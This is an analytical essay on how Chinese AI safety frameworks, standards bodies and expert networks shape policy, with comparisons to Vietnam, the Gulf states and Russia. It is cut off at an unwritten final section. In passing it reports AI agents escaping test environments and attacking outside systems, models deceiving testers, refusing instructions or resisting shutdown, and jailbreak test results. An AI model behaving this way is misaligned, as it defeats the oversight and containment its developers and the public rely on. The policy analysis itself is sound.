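TC260 is part of China's national standards administration and works under the guidance of the CAC. It drafts documents through working groups that include companies, universities and state institutes. In 2016 it let Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and IBM take part, so foreign companies that operate in China are not necessarily excluded. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that TC260 also invites experts to help with particular standards.

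TC260's January 2026 draft guide to AI applications lists Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Xiaomi, Ant and a ByteDance subsidiary as participants, alongside two state banks and the data centres of several ministries. Companies therefore help write the standards they will have to follow. They know what is technically possible, but few have a reason to propose a limit that could delay their own models.

TC260 organised 26 institutes, universities and companies for the latest AI Safety Governance Framework, according to the Korean news site OhmyNews (2026). Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two bodies, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre under the CAC. An expert with a proposal for the framework probably has to persuade people at bodies like these, who work much closer to the regulator than CnAISDA's founders do.

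### Loss of control in three versions

TC260 released its first framework in September 2024 to carry out the government's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control. It also warned that AI could make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons easier for non-experts to design and obtain, and wanted developers to keep such sensitive knowledge out of the training data.

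A year later, in version 2.0, the drafters added that AI might make a sudden and unexpected leap in intelligence before it seeks power. NDTV's *Explained*, which carries a Reuters report, compares the two texts. Version 2.0 also made "preventing loss of control" a principle, which an expert commentary on the CAC's website later said was meant to guard against risks to human survival.

The 2025 text also uses *shikong* in discussing weapons, for knowledge and abilities that slip out of control and reach terrorists. The term therefore covers both an AI system escaping its makers' control and people misusing one. These risks call for quite different precautions. For example, a company could block every question about nerve agents and still have a model that resists shutdown.

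In version 3.0, from September 2026, TC260 stopped treating loss of control mainly as a distant possibility. Its list of risks inherent in AI models, which previously included hallucinations and security flaws, now also includes deceiving testers and refusing instructions. The principle on loss of control now singles out AI agents. In the preface, the drafters say that AI systems have begun to improve themselves recursively, and ask whether their development could outpace human foresight and control. They also want research into shared rules for handling catastrophic risks.

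Two weeks before the release, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. OpenAI's agents had done that in July. That attack is a more likely reason for the change than a conversation at a conference, because every official who worked on AI would have read about it. Concordia AI says that Zhou, Xue Lan and Yoshua Bengio discussed recursive self-improvement at its July forum, but many other people also discussed the topic that summer.

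OhmyNews finds that version 3.0 covers the catastrophic risks under debate in the United States, but that its largest changes concern agents and robots. Under an appendix on agents, a company should give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, require human approval for high-risk actions, and withdraw an agent's credentials when retiring it. OhmyNews compares these measures to personnel management. They address what an agent may do in an office, while foreign safety frameworks mostly address whether a company should have built or released the underlying model.

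TC260 has something like a set of thresholds. Since 2025 it has sorted AI risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. Only the intelligence criterion resembles a foreign capability threshold. By the other two, a mediocre model used in a hospital might need more attention than a highly capable unreleased one, which is the kind of model that foreign safety frameworks mainly address.

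Open models make this gap more important. TC260 points out that people can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards, and that its developer can't then repair every copy. Several leading Chinese companies release open models. For them, a threshold is most effective when applied before release, while the model's scale of use is still zero.

### Do companies have to obey?

Companies do not have to follow any of the three frameworks. The Carnegie Endowment suggested in 2025 that the frameworks might preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. Geopolitechs argues that the CAC uses TC260's yearly updates to maintain its influence without rushing out more binding rules.

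The force of a Chinese standard depends partly on its type. The code GB marks a mandatory national standard, GB/T a recommended one and GB/Z a technical guide. The difference is smaller in practice, because regulators can use a recommended standard to judge a company's application. The generative AI standard of April 2025 is recommended, but it gives specific criteria for the safety assessments that the CAC's 2023 rules require. It was one of China's first national AI security standards, which focused on current harms rather than frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China.

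Standards on agents may go further. In early 2026 TC260 published a report that identified eleven threats from agents and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. It dealt mostly with ordinary problems such as leaked data, but it also recommended limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. In May the CAC, MIIT and NDRC named "operational loss of control" as a security risk for agents and told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. Work has also begun on a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse told Reuters would be the world's first.

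The drafters could include a test of whether an agent obeys a command to stop, which would turn a concern that Chinese scientists share with foreign colleagues into a legal requirement. They could instead interpret loss of control as a matter of permissions and passwords. Either approach would fit the wording of the May policy.

Zhang and colleagues, who include researchers at Tsinghua, Fudan, Tongji and Oxford, propose a way to add the missing thresholds to Chinese rules. They build on the four phases of China's emergency system: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. They argue that publishing thresholds and planned safeguards counts as prevention and that testing models regularly counts as early warning, and they recommend that regulators require developers to do both. They also point out that the EU's code of practice and laws in California and New York already call for large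 developers to have frameworks covering these measures.

This is clever because it makes a foreign method look like something the Chinese government already does for floods and epidemics. Officials have accepted the first half of the argument. In September 2025, TC260 issued a guide to AI emergencies that uses the same four phases and four severity levels and recommends automatic monitoring of model inputs and outputs. But Concordia AI noted that the guide did not explicitly address frontier risks. A company can therefore follow it without assessing whether its next model will be too dangerous to release.

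### Have the companies kept their promises?

By October 2025, none of the three Chinese signatories had met their Seoul pledges, though AI Frontiers also called compliance in other countries patchy. Concordia AI found that only three of the thirteen Chinese developers it examined had published risk evaluation results.

That figure measures publication, and some companies test without publishing. DeepSeek has reportedly checked its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks but did not disclose the evaluations, according to Zhang and colleagues. So its absence from the second round of commitments doesn't prove that it ignores these risks. But outsiders can't tell how hard the tests were, or what DeepSeek would have done if a model had failed.

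Concordia AI now also tests models itself, so it does not have to rely on companies' accounts. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of its testing platform a few weeks earlier, so part of the rise may reflect a change in the tests. The tests measure how models behave, so a company could keep every promise it made in 2024 and still score badly.

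Some companies showed signs of changed conduct in the autumn. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance set up a safety department, and Moonshot curbed the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. Moonshot may have acted partly because researchers had said in August that its Kimi K3 bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. A safety framework would typically call for measures like restrictions and staged releases, but without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether a company followed a rule or made an exception.

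### CAICT's order of priorities

CAICT organises the company pledges, tests models and helps write standards, so its view of the risks influences Chinese developers. Companies take part by joining the Alliance or registering their models for assessment. In a 58-page report in November 2025, CAICT ranked risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to AI Safety in China, it gave loss of control of artificial general intelligence a medium-to-low priority. CAICT judged that the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term, and that the technology was immature. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

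Data leaks from chatbots ranked slightly higher, at medium priority, because they were much more likely, though less serious. Ranking risks by likelihood and severity is a reasonable way to plan inspectors' work, but it works badly for a catastrophe that leaves no chance to recover and learn from it. It also delays preparation until the technology has matured, when a company may already have released the model.

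CAICT treated cyberattacks as much more urgent and published its results. It tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated two of them high risk and nine medium risk. Testers without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The models refused fewer than 40% of advanced attempts to trick them.

The report oddly did not discuss biological or chemical weapons, even though CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had spoken publicly about the importance of these risks. According to Concordia AI, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank had also warned of such misuse at CnAISDA's session in Shanghai four months earlier.

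CAICT knows about foreign safety work, so ignorance of it doesn't explain CAICT's priorities. Four people from CAICT, the Alliance and two ministries wrote a separate CAICT report on AI safety, published in January 2026. ChinAI found that the report cites Stanford University's annual survey of AI and German research on how users get around a model's safeguards. CAICT has also observed that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests are more concerned with domestic laws, policies and values. In the preface to the January report, CAICT presents safety as necessary for industry's growth.

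CAICT has also narrowed some of its published testing. Its April 2024 safety benchmark included tests of whether models seek power or show hostility to humanity. A year later, CAICT reported only on hallucinations, in which a model makes things up. It may have continued the other tests privately, or found them uninformative about the models of the time.

Under CAICT's method, new evidence that loss of control is likely should raise the priority of that risk. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 provide some evidence, although they were far from the self-aware general intelligence CAICT had in mind when it made the ranking.

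## How do the channels differ in Vietnam and other authoritarian states?

Vietnam has passed a comprehensive AI law, which China has put off since 2023. The science ministry wrote the first draft in about a month and took much of it from the European Union's AI Act. Foreign technology companies influenced the final text more visibly than any Vietnamese expert with a role abroad. In the Gulf monarchies, some members of international AI bodies are officials or royal appointees, so ideas reach policymakers more directly, but fewer people have a chance to object to them.

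None of these countries develops frontier AI. They import it or do without it, so their policies mostly cover how people use AI rather than how companies build it.

### Less than four months from order to law

The Party set the direction. The science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, said the AI law was urgently needed to "institutionalise the Politburo's resolutions", according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam’s first AI Law to take effect from March 2026* (2025). The most important of these, Resolution 57 of December 2024, made science, technology and digital transformation a national priority. As in China, the leaders left others to work out what that meant for AI.

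In June 2025 Vietnam's National Assembly included some provisions on AI in a law on the digital technology industry. In late August the government told the science ministry to write a separate AI law, and a draft was public by late September, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). The consultation closed on 20 October, the day the assembly began its autumn session. The assembly debated the draft on 21 November and passed it on 10 December, with 429 of 434 deputies in favour, according to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

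VJST's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the ministry's own journal, describes the ministry as the lead drafter and a "coordination hub" for other ministries, experts, companies and researchers. A Chinese agency would have had to bargain more with its rivals. Experts who wanted to change the Vietnamese draft knew to approach the ministry. If it refused, their main alternative was the assembly's science committee, which reviewed the draft and asked for changes.

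Neither VJST nor VietnamPlus identifies the experts whom the ministry consulted, though both name the minister and VJST names the committee's chairwoman. The experts may have included Vietnamese specialists who have worked abroad. One of the best known, Bui Hai Hung, left Google DeepMind in 2019 to run an AI laboratory for Vingroup, the country's largest private conglomerate. But his career doesn't show that he influenced the law. The minister used to run Viettel, a military-owned telecoms company, so he had less need of outsiders to explain the industry to him.

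The timetable probably mattered more than anyone's contacts. Officials with a month to write a law will look for a text they can adapt, and the EU had published one in 2024.

### What the drafters took from Europe

According to VietnamPlus, the drafters used the EU and South Korea as models for strict safeguards on high-risk systems, and Japan as a model for promoting the industry. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* attributes much of the law's conceptual content to the EU's act. Baker McKenzie (2026) also sees the resemblance but finds many discrepancies and vague provisions.

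The best evidence of copying is in a part of the draft that did not become law. The version of 10 October, Vietnam's National Assembly's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), has a section on general-purpose models. The most powerful of these could pose "systemic risk", meaning harm that spreads widely through the economy or across borders. Their providers would have had four extra duties:

1. Evaluate the model with standardised methods, including adversarial testing, or red teaming.
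2. Monitor and reduce systemic risks.
3. Record serious incidents and report them to the authorities.
4. Keep the model secure against cyberattacks.

Article 55 of the EU's act lists the same four duties in the same order. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computing power, while the Vietnamese drafters left the government to set the threshold. Under both texts, a provider could argue that its model did not belong in the category.

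This is a much closer match than the shared phrases in Xi Jinping's speeches. But anyone can download the EU's act, so the match isn't evidence that a particular expert or meeting was the source.

The drafters also proposed a ban of their own, on developing or using AI to oppose the Vietnamese state.

### How the rules for advanced models disappeared

The final text, Vietnam's National Assembly's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), treats advanced models quite differently.

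| Subject | Draft of 10 October 2025 | Law of 10 December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk levels | Unacceptable, high, medium and low | High, medium and low, with a separate article on prohibited acts |
| General-purpose models | Developers assess risks, publish basic information and keep technical records, with lighter duties for most open-source models | No separate duties; the state invests in building such models |
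| Models with systemic risk | Four extra duties; the authorities may suspend or ban a model | No such category |
| High-risk systems | Conformity assessment before release | Kept; the prime minister decides which systems need outside certification |
| Social scoring | Banned when it leads to unfair treatment in unrelated settings, including by state agencies | No specific ban |
| Work inside a company | Exempt if it affects nobody outside | No general exemption, but most duties start when a system goes into service |
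| Coordination | National commission under the prime minister, with experts and business people among its members | Science ministry |

A conformity assessment checks whether a system meets the law's requirements, for example that people can supervise it and intervene.

On 21 November the assembly's science committee asked for provisions against risks from foundation models. It also asked for rules on internal testing, because a high-risk system can cause a serious accident before anyone outside the company uses it. The exemption for internal work disappeared, which met part of the committee's request on testing, but the committee seems to have lost on foundation models. MLex's *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms* reported that a revised draft reduced the duties for general-purpose models.

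The most likely reason is that the duties would have fallen almost entirely on foreign companies. Vietnam had no company whose models came near a European threshold for systemic risk, and it is a small market for OpenAI or Google. If Vietnam had ordered either company to test a model more thoroughly, the company might have withheld it. The final law mentions general-purpose models only as something the state should help Vietnamese organisations build.

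The rules that followed also focus on how AI is used. In July 2026 the prime minister issued the 46-entry list of high-risk systems, according to Morrison Foerster. The entries fall into six sectors, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). A hospital or bank that adopts a listed system has to meet the requirements, but a model's general abilities matter little until somebody puts it to a listed use.

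Vietnam's law requires that people be able to control and intervene in everything an AI system does, and it prohibits anyone from disabling the mechanisms for doing so. Xue Lan's committee in China had put a similar idea into ethical norms that carried no penalties. Vietnam's ban applies to people, so a model that resisted shutdown would not itself break the law. If its resistance caused a serious incident, the developer and provider would have to suspend, recall or repair the model, but they have no specific duty to test for that behaviour beforehand.

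### The experts lose their seats

The proposed national commission would have given experts a formal channel to the prime minister. The 6 October version of the Vietnamese National Assembly's draft AI law, *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), reserved at least 30% of the seats for people from outside the state. A version four days later replaced that minimum with a "suitable" proportion of experts, scientists and business people, and by December the commission had been dropped.

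The commission might have done little, but its members would have had a reason to meet the prime minister regularly and could have designated a model as a systemic risk. Without the commission, an expert depends on an invitation from the ministry, which can still consult whomever it likes and is also responsible for promoting AI.

### What foreign companies asked for

The companies' requests are easier to follow because they published them. The software industry's submission, BSA's *Vietnam* (2025), sent on the last day of the consultation, asked the ministry to concentrate on high-risk systems and to drop requirements to store data in Vietnam. It also asked for more time to adapt, and for developers to have different duties from the organisations that use their systems.

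A draft without the data requirement came out just after the assembly's debate, according to MLex's *Vietnam removes data localization requirements in new draft AI law*. The companies had already asked for this change and had a route to the drafters. That is stronger evidence of influence on this law than exists for any named Vietnamese expert. But others wanted the same change. Vietnam was negotiating a trade agreement with the United States that autumn, and the talks covered digital trade. Vietnamese start-ups that rent foreign computing services also had no reason to support the requirement.

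The companies had less success on timing. Most existing systems have until March 2027 to comply, and those in health, education and finance have until September 2027. But the government signed the first detailed rules, Decree 142, on 30 April 2026 and brought them into force the next day, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). The decree did leave out a requirement for companies to operate locally, which the prime minister had rejected, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam*.

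Three weeks later, several industry associations wrote to the prime minister (BSA's *Vietnam*, 2026), arguing that general-purpose AI should not count as high or medium risk by default. They evidently feared that officials would classify it that way under the decree, so the argument about advanced models may not be over.

### Laos, Cuba and North Korea

China was the only single-party state with members on the UN advisory body of 2023–24. Smaller states hear foreign ideas about AI in other ways, including through UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Its member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and it has since worked with governments, including those of Vietnam, Laos and Cuba, on readiness assessments.

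In a UNESCO readiness assessment, local specialists and officials answer a long questionnaire about the country's laws, research, skills and infrastructure, then recommend what to do next. This can give a local academic access to ministers that he would otherwise lack. But UNESCO supplies the questions, so its priorities partly determine which gaps the assessment finds. An assessment can be credited with more than access only if a later rule follows one of its recommendations.

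Laos also takes part in the AI work of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In 2024, the year Laos chaired it, ASEAN published a voluntary guide to AI governance. A small ministry can adopt such a guide almost whole, which saves work but leaves little for a local expert to add.

Cuba has used diplomacy mainly to demand access to technology. In September 2023 it hosted a science and technology summit of the G77, a large group of developing countries, and in 2024 its government approved a national AI strategy. OpenAI doesn't offer its services in Cuba. Getting access to a good model is therefore a more immediate concern for Cuban officials than losing control of a frontier one.

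North Korea has AI researchers, but sanctions make contact with them difficult. Since 2016 the UN Security Council has required countries to suspend most scientific cooperation with people the North Korean state sponsors. Hyuk Kim's 2024 survey of the country's AI research for the website 38 North found joint work with Chinese scholars and possible military uses. The joint work is evidence of technical contact, but it doesn't show who, if anyone, advises Kim Jong Un about the risks of AI. Microsoft and OpenAI reported in 2024 that North Korean hackers had used OpenAI's models, so the country uses some foreign AI without its makers' consent.

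### The Gulf sends its officials

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are monarchies without political parties. The UAE's member of the UN advisory body was Omar Al Olama, who became the country's first minister for AI in 2017. He served in a personal capacity, but a minister can hardly act independently of his government.

A minister who hears a good proposal at a UN meeting can tell his staff to start work on it the next day. Zeng Yi would have to write a report, find an official to read it, and hope that a ministry took it up. At each step, somebody can reject the idea, weaken it, or notice that it is wrong. A minister's own staff are badly placed to notice such mistakes.

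Al Olama already had firm opinions when he arrived at the UN. He has often compared heavy regulation of AI to the Ottoman Empire's supposed ban on the printing press, which he blames for the region's decline. In China or the West, an independent scientist could dispute the comparison at a seminar and might persuade an undecided official. In the UAE, Al Olama both represents the country abroad and is the official who would need persuading.

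Al Olama's case is also hard to use as evidence. He was on the UN body in 2024 when the UAE issued an AI charter that included human oversight among its principles. But the same principle was in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, and he could have favoured it all along. Nobody had to write a memo to convince him, so there is none that could show whether his UN role influenced the charter.

Al Olama does not have final authority over the most advanced systems either. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs both Abu Dhabi's council on AI and G42, the country's main AI company. In December 2023 G42's chief executive said it would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners, and the following April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion. Foreign contacts clearly changed G42's conduct, but the pressure came from people who controlled chips and money,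 and expert advice played little part.

Saudi Arabia's member, Latifa al-Abdulkarim, was closer to the Chinese pattern. She teaches computer science at King Saud University and belonged to the Shura Council, whose members the king appoints. The council can propose laws but can't pass them, so she had an official advisory role.

The Saudi Data and AI Authority has more power. In September 2023 it published ethics principles that sort AI systems into four levels of risk, much as the EU does. The UN body did not yet exist, so al-Abdulkarim's seat on it can't have influenced them. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the authority and Humain, a state-owned AI company founded in 2025, so he would have a conflict of interest if the authority wanted to delay one of Humain's models.

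Both countries build their own models, such as the UAE's Falcon and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, but they rely on American companies for frontier systems and the chips to run them. Their most important international conversations about AI are therefore with these companies. An American condition on who may use a data centre could affect AI safety in either country more than anything its representatives learn at the UN.

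### Russia's diplomats and its state bank

Russia has several parties in parliament, but none can realistically remove Vladimir Putin. The Russian member of the UN advisory body was Anna Abramova, who directs the AI centre at MGIMO University in Moscow. MGIMO belongs to the foreign ministry and trains many of its diplomats, so she was well placed to brief them.

Russia's main channel for domestic AI policy is Sber, the country's largest bank, which is majority state-owned. In 2019 Putin told the government to prepare a national AI strategy with Sber's participation, and he approved the strategy that October. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, was once Putin's economy minister. Sber also develops the GigaChat models and helped organise the alliance of companies behind Russia's voluntary AI ethics code of 2021.

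Sber has an obvious interest in a strategy that supports companies like itself. It had Putin's attention years before the UN created its panel, so its influence owes little to any international role. Abramova had an international role, but her seat alone does not show that she influenced Sber or the Kremlin. Zeng and Xue combine an international role with access to domestic policymakers. In Russia these are split between two institutions, and Sber has the better access.

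Western sanctions have since cut Sber off from many partners. At the end of 2024, Putin told the government and Sber to cooperate more closely with China on AI. Russian developers trail the frontier, and some build on Chinese open models. The safety of those models depends largely on decisions already made in China.

### The regimes compared

The results below differ in strength, and several have no proven link to the person who represented the country abroad.

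| State | Who represents it abroad | Main channel at home | Frontier developers | A documented result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Scientists and scholars such as Zeng and Xue, alongside diplomats | Ministries, official committees and standards bodies | Yes | CnAISDA, which gave China a counterpart to foreign safety institutes |
| Vietnam | Mostly officials | Science ministry, under Politburo resolutions | No; imports frontier AI | A law with European concepts but no separate duties for advanced models |
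| Laos | Officials, partly through ASEAN | Government ministries | No; imports AI | Work with UNESCO on a readiness assessment |
| Cuba | Diplomats, partly through the G77 | Government ministries | No; limited access to foreign models | Work with UNESCO on a readiness assessment |
| North Korea | Diplomats; scientists have few lawful contacts | Unclear from outside | No; some illicit use of foreign models | Joint research with Chinese scholars |
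| UAE | Al Olama, the AI minister | Al Olama's office; Sheikh Tahnoon for chips and investment | No; has its own models but imports frontier AI | G42's promise to give up Chinese hardware |
| Saudi Arabia | Al-Abdulkarim, an academic and royal appointee | Data and AI authority under the crown prince | No; has its own models but imports frontier AI | Ethics principles with four risk levels, published before she joined the UN body |
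| Russia | Abramova of MGIMO | Sber and the Kremlin | No; has its own models and uses Chinese ones | A national strategy that Sber helped to prepare |

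## Do the experts influence the party, or does the party use them?

Both descriptions are partly true, but so far the Party has gained more from the experts than they have from it. By the end of 2026 the government had adopted many of their phrases and parts of their less demanding proposals, such as emergency planning, but no rule that would stop a Chinese company from building or releasing a model because people might lose control of it. New models, cyberattacks and talks with Washington explain the timing of the leaders' warnings better than the experts' efforts do.

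### The case for influence

In August 2024, a month after the Third Plenum called for oversight of AI safety, Sheehan published *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. In Singer and colleagues' later account of how such a change could have come about, joint statements with famous foreigners made AI safety respectable in China. In May 2023, Zeng Yi and other Chinese academics and business leaders signed one from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Bletchley summit then gave these people an institution to ask for, and CnAISDA gave them a formal platform. No treaty obliged China to do any of this. The three researchers argue that the ideas spread because they could serve China's own interests.

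Officials outside the group also took up the theme. After the plenum, an official from Jiangsu province wrote in the *People's Daily* that China should study "frontier safety technology" and keep general-purpose models controllable. In March 2025 Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, warned that AI might open Pandora's box.

The party's treatment of Andrew Yao is perhaps the best argument that the experts influence the party. In July 2024, shortly after Xi's letter to him, Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Seven months later he was on the programme when CnAISDA launched in Paris. The party had no need of someone who talks like this if it wanted only harmless figureheads.

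Singer and colleagues are cautious about the experts' influence and call their position a minority one within Chinese AI policy. In June 2025 they proposed a test of whether CnAISDA mattered at home. If it did, top leaders would engage seriously with frontier safety at the next World AI Conference, and concrete commitments would follow. A month later Premier Li Qiang presented a thirteen-point plan for governing AI and proposed a new international organisation, and Chinese companies revised their voluntary pledges. The experts got attention, but no company was newly required to test its models for catastrophic risks.

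### The case that the Party is using them

Sceptics think the Party sends respected scientists abroad to make China look responsible, picks people who won't embarrass it, and makes its decisions without them. ChinaTalk's anonymous writer argued that the Party picks the lecturers who address the Politburo in this way.

In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) argues that Beijing wants international rules that entrench state control of AI, as its domestic rules do, and hopes that developing countries will support them. That would give the party a motive to use its experts. While the Trump administration withdraws from international bodies, Chinese academics, companies and state-organised "non-governmental" groups fill the space it leaves. Basu doesn't discuss Yao or Xue Lan, but if he is right, their warnings about a shared danger, however sincere, help diplomats whose main aims are different.

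To test what Chinese companies mean by safety, Alex Colville of the China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models listed none, and their output included the claim that the government was working hard to preserve every ethnic group's traditions. Alibaba's model listed some programmes but also promoted official ones. Zhipu regularly sends people to international safety meetings, yet its model produced a denial that Taiwan had ever had a "democratization process".

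Colville also found that ten of the seventeen companies that signed the December 2024 safety commitments contributed to the standard that requires companies to test for politically unacceptable answers. So did two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. Colville takes this to show that the Party's political meaning of safety comes first even for people who discuss the other meaning with foreigners. It also supports his opponents' view, because it shows scientists with foreign contacts drafting standards alongside officials and companies.

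The sceptics' claim that the Party selects these experts for loyalty is their weakest, because no published record shows how officials judged Yao or Zeng, and neither man is bland. The desire for prestige abroad also can't explain everything the government has done. TC260 included loss of control in a framework meant for Chinese developers, and Xi raised the danger of runaway technology with the Politburo, where there was no foreign audience.

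### Why did the leaders' warnings get stronger?

In April 2025, Xi called the risks of AI unprecedented. In January 2026 he spoke of technology out of control, and in July 2026 he warned about loss of control of AI. If other events explain when he made these statements, the experts deserve less credit for them.

Xiaomeng Lu's explanation, in DigiChina's forum, is that Chinese models caught up. While they lagged, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. If so, warnings should follow Chinese breakthroughs. The first warning came three months after DeepSeek released R1. The July speech coincided with the launch of Moonshot's powerful Kimi K3, although Xi's staff must have started work on the speech earlier. But no Chinese model had caused a comparable stir just before January 2026, and China's UN ambassador was already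 talking about a "runaway wild horse" in July 2023, when Chinese models were well behind. The leaders also first reacted to R1 with enthusiasm, and within weeks both Li and Xi had met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

If dangerous foreign models and accidents were the cause, the language should have changed little before the spring of 2026, when Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. It should have changed again after July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face. Xi's first two warnings came too early to fit this explanation. The third fits the Mythos decision but hardly fits the attack, because OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, three days after Xi spoke.

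Accidents are a much better explanation for what Chinese agencies did next. TC260 rewrote its framework in September, and the commerce ministry proposed a ban on exporting AI attack tools in October. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the NDRC said in early November it was speeding up new safety standards for developers.

If diplomacy explains the leaders' warnings, they should use their strongest words in front of foreigners and close to summits. The July speech fits well, since Xi gave it at an international conference two months after Trump's visit to Beijing. In March 2026 the defence ministry insisted that humans must lead in military uses of AI. That statement also fits, because it was a convenient way to criticise Washington. According to MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control*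 (2026), the ministry was responding to reports that the American armed forces were using AI without restrictions.

Xi made the other two statements to the Politburo, though, when China and the United States had no formal talks on AI. The January remarks fit this explanation especially poorly because Xinhua's first summary left out the words about technology getting out of control, which officials who wanted to impress foreigners would have included. The full text appeared in June, after the two governments had agreed to start talks. Unless editors added the words later, diplomacy may explain why the Party published them but not why Xi said them.

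Winning over the developing world is a less convincing reason to talk about runaway AI. Most poorer countries want access, training and cheap models, and Xi offered them those separately. Lu thinks the intended audience was broader. More than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state had signed a call for binding red lines on AI in 2025. A country that wants to sell its models around the world has reason to show that it shares their concerns.

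January 2026 is the hardest date to explain in any of the three ways, which makes it the best evidence for the experts' influence. TC260 had made preventing loss of control a principle four months earlier, so the phrase was available to Xi's staff. But Yu Xiaohui, who lectured that day, is an unlikely source of alarm, because CAICT, which he runs, had ranked loss of control of general AI as a medium-to-low priority only two months before. The experts had also been making the same argument steadily since 2023, which can't explain why a leader speaks up in a particular month. As with Gorbachev's advisers, it is easier to credit them with supplying the words than with prompting the leader to speak.

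### What the scientists asked for and what they got

The scientists' joint statements are a harder test, because they contain requests that would require China to give something up. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, gives the text that participants signed at the first IDAIS meeting, near Oxford. The signatories asked governments to register powerful models and to require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed certain red lines.

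Five months later, in Beijing, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five such lines. Under these, an AI system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, give people substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about any of this. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), signed in Venice that September, added the safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that a system is safe. A fourth statement, from Shanghai in July 2025, urged cooperation against AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend.

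These were the main requests in the first three statements:

| Request | Where | Chinese policy at the end of 2026 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Register the most advanced models | Oxford, Beijing, Venice | Companies must file public chatbots with the CAC; research and internal models are exempt | Partly adopted |
| Support dedicated AI safety institutes | Oxford, Venice | CnAISDA exists but has no known budget or staff of its own | Partly adopted |
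| Track incidents and prepare for emergencies | Oxford, Venice | A voluntary TC260 guide that does not explicitly address frontier risks, and an agreed incident channel with Washington | Partly adopted |
| Set red lines and require developers to show they won't cross them | Oxford, Beijing, Venice | Shanghai AI Lab's red lines are voluntary; the CAC's checks before launch mostly concern content | Absent |
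| Require independent audits of frontier developers | Oxford, Venice | Ethics committees review research projects, but no rule requires outside audits of frontier models | Absent |
| Spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety | Oxford, Beijing | No published target | Absent |
| Make access to markets depend on global safety standards | Beijing; an option in Venice | No such condition | Absent |

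The requests that were easier for companies to meet did better, as one would expect if China has adapted to outside pressure without changing its beliefs. A filing system and an emergency guide annoy companies, but a red line could force one of them to give up its best model.

The scientists contributed less, even to the partial successes, than readers might conclude from the table. The CAC issued its chatbot rules in July 2023, three months before the Oxford statement, to control what chatbots say. China already had a long history of emergency planning. Only the safety institute clearly depended on people who had signed these statements.

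No major government is known to require developers to spend a third of their research budget on safety, so the table does not show that China is uniquely resistant. But the EU, California and New York now expect large developers to have safety frameworks, and China has chosen not to impose any such duty. The experts may also need more time. The idea of common security took less than four years to get from the Palme report into Soviet policy, and the Oxford statement was just over three years old at the end of 2026.

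The Chinese wording closest to the IDAIS texts is in the document that CnAISDA's founders handed out in Paris. In Beijing, the scientists had wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese version of the Paris document contains almost a translation of this, a call for the means to curb the distribution and operation of dangerous models. The phrase "early warning thresholds", which appeared only in the English version, came from the Venice statement. These similarities show where CnAISDA got its language, but Yao and Xue had signed statements in the series before they helped to build CnAISDA, so they were largely repeating themselves. The phrase about dangerous models would be much better evidence of influence if it appeared in a regulation.

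### The export controls of October 2026

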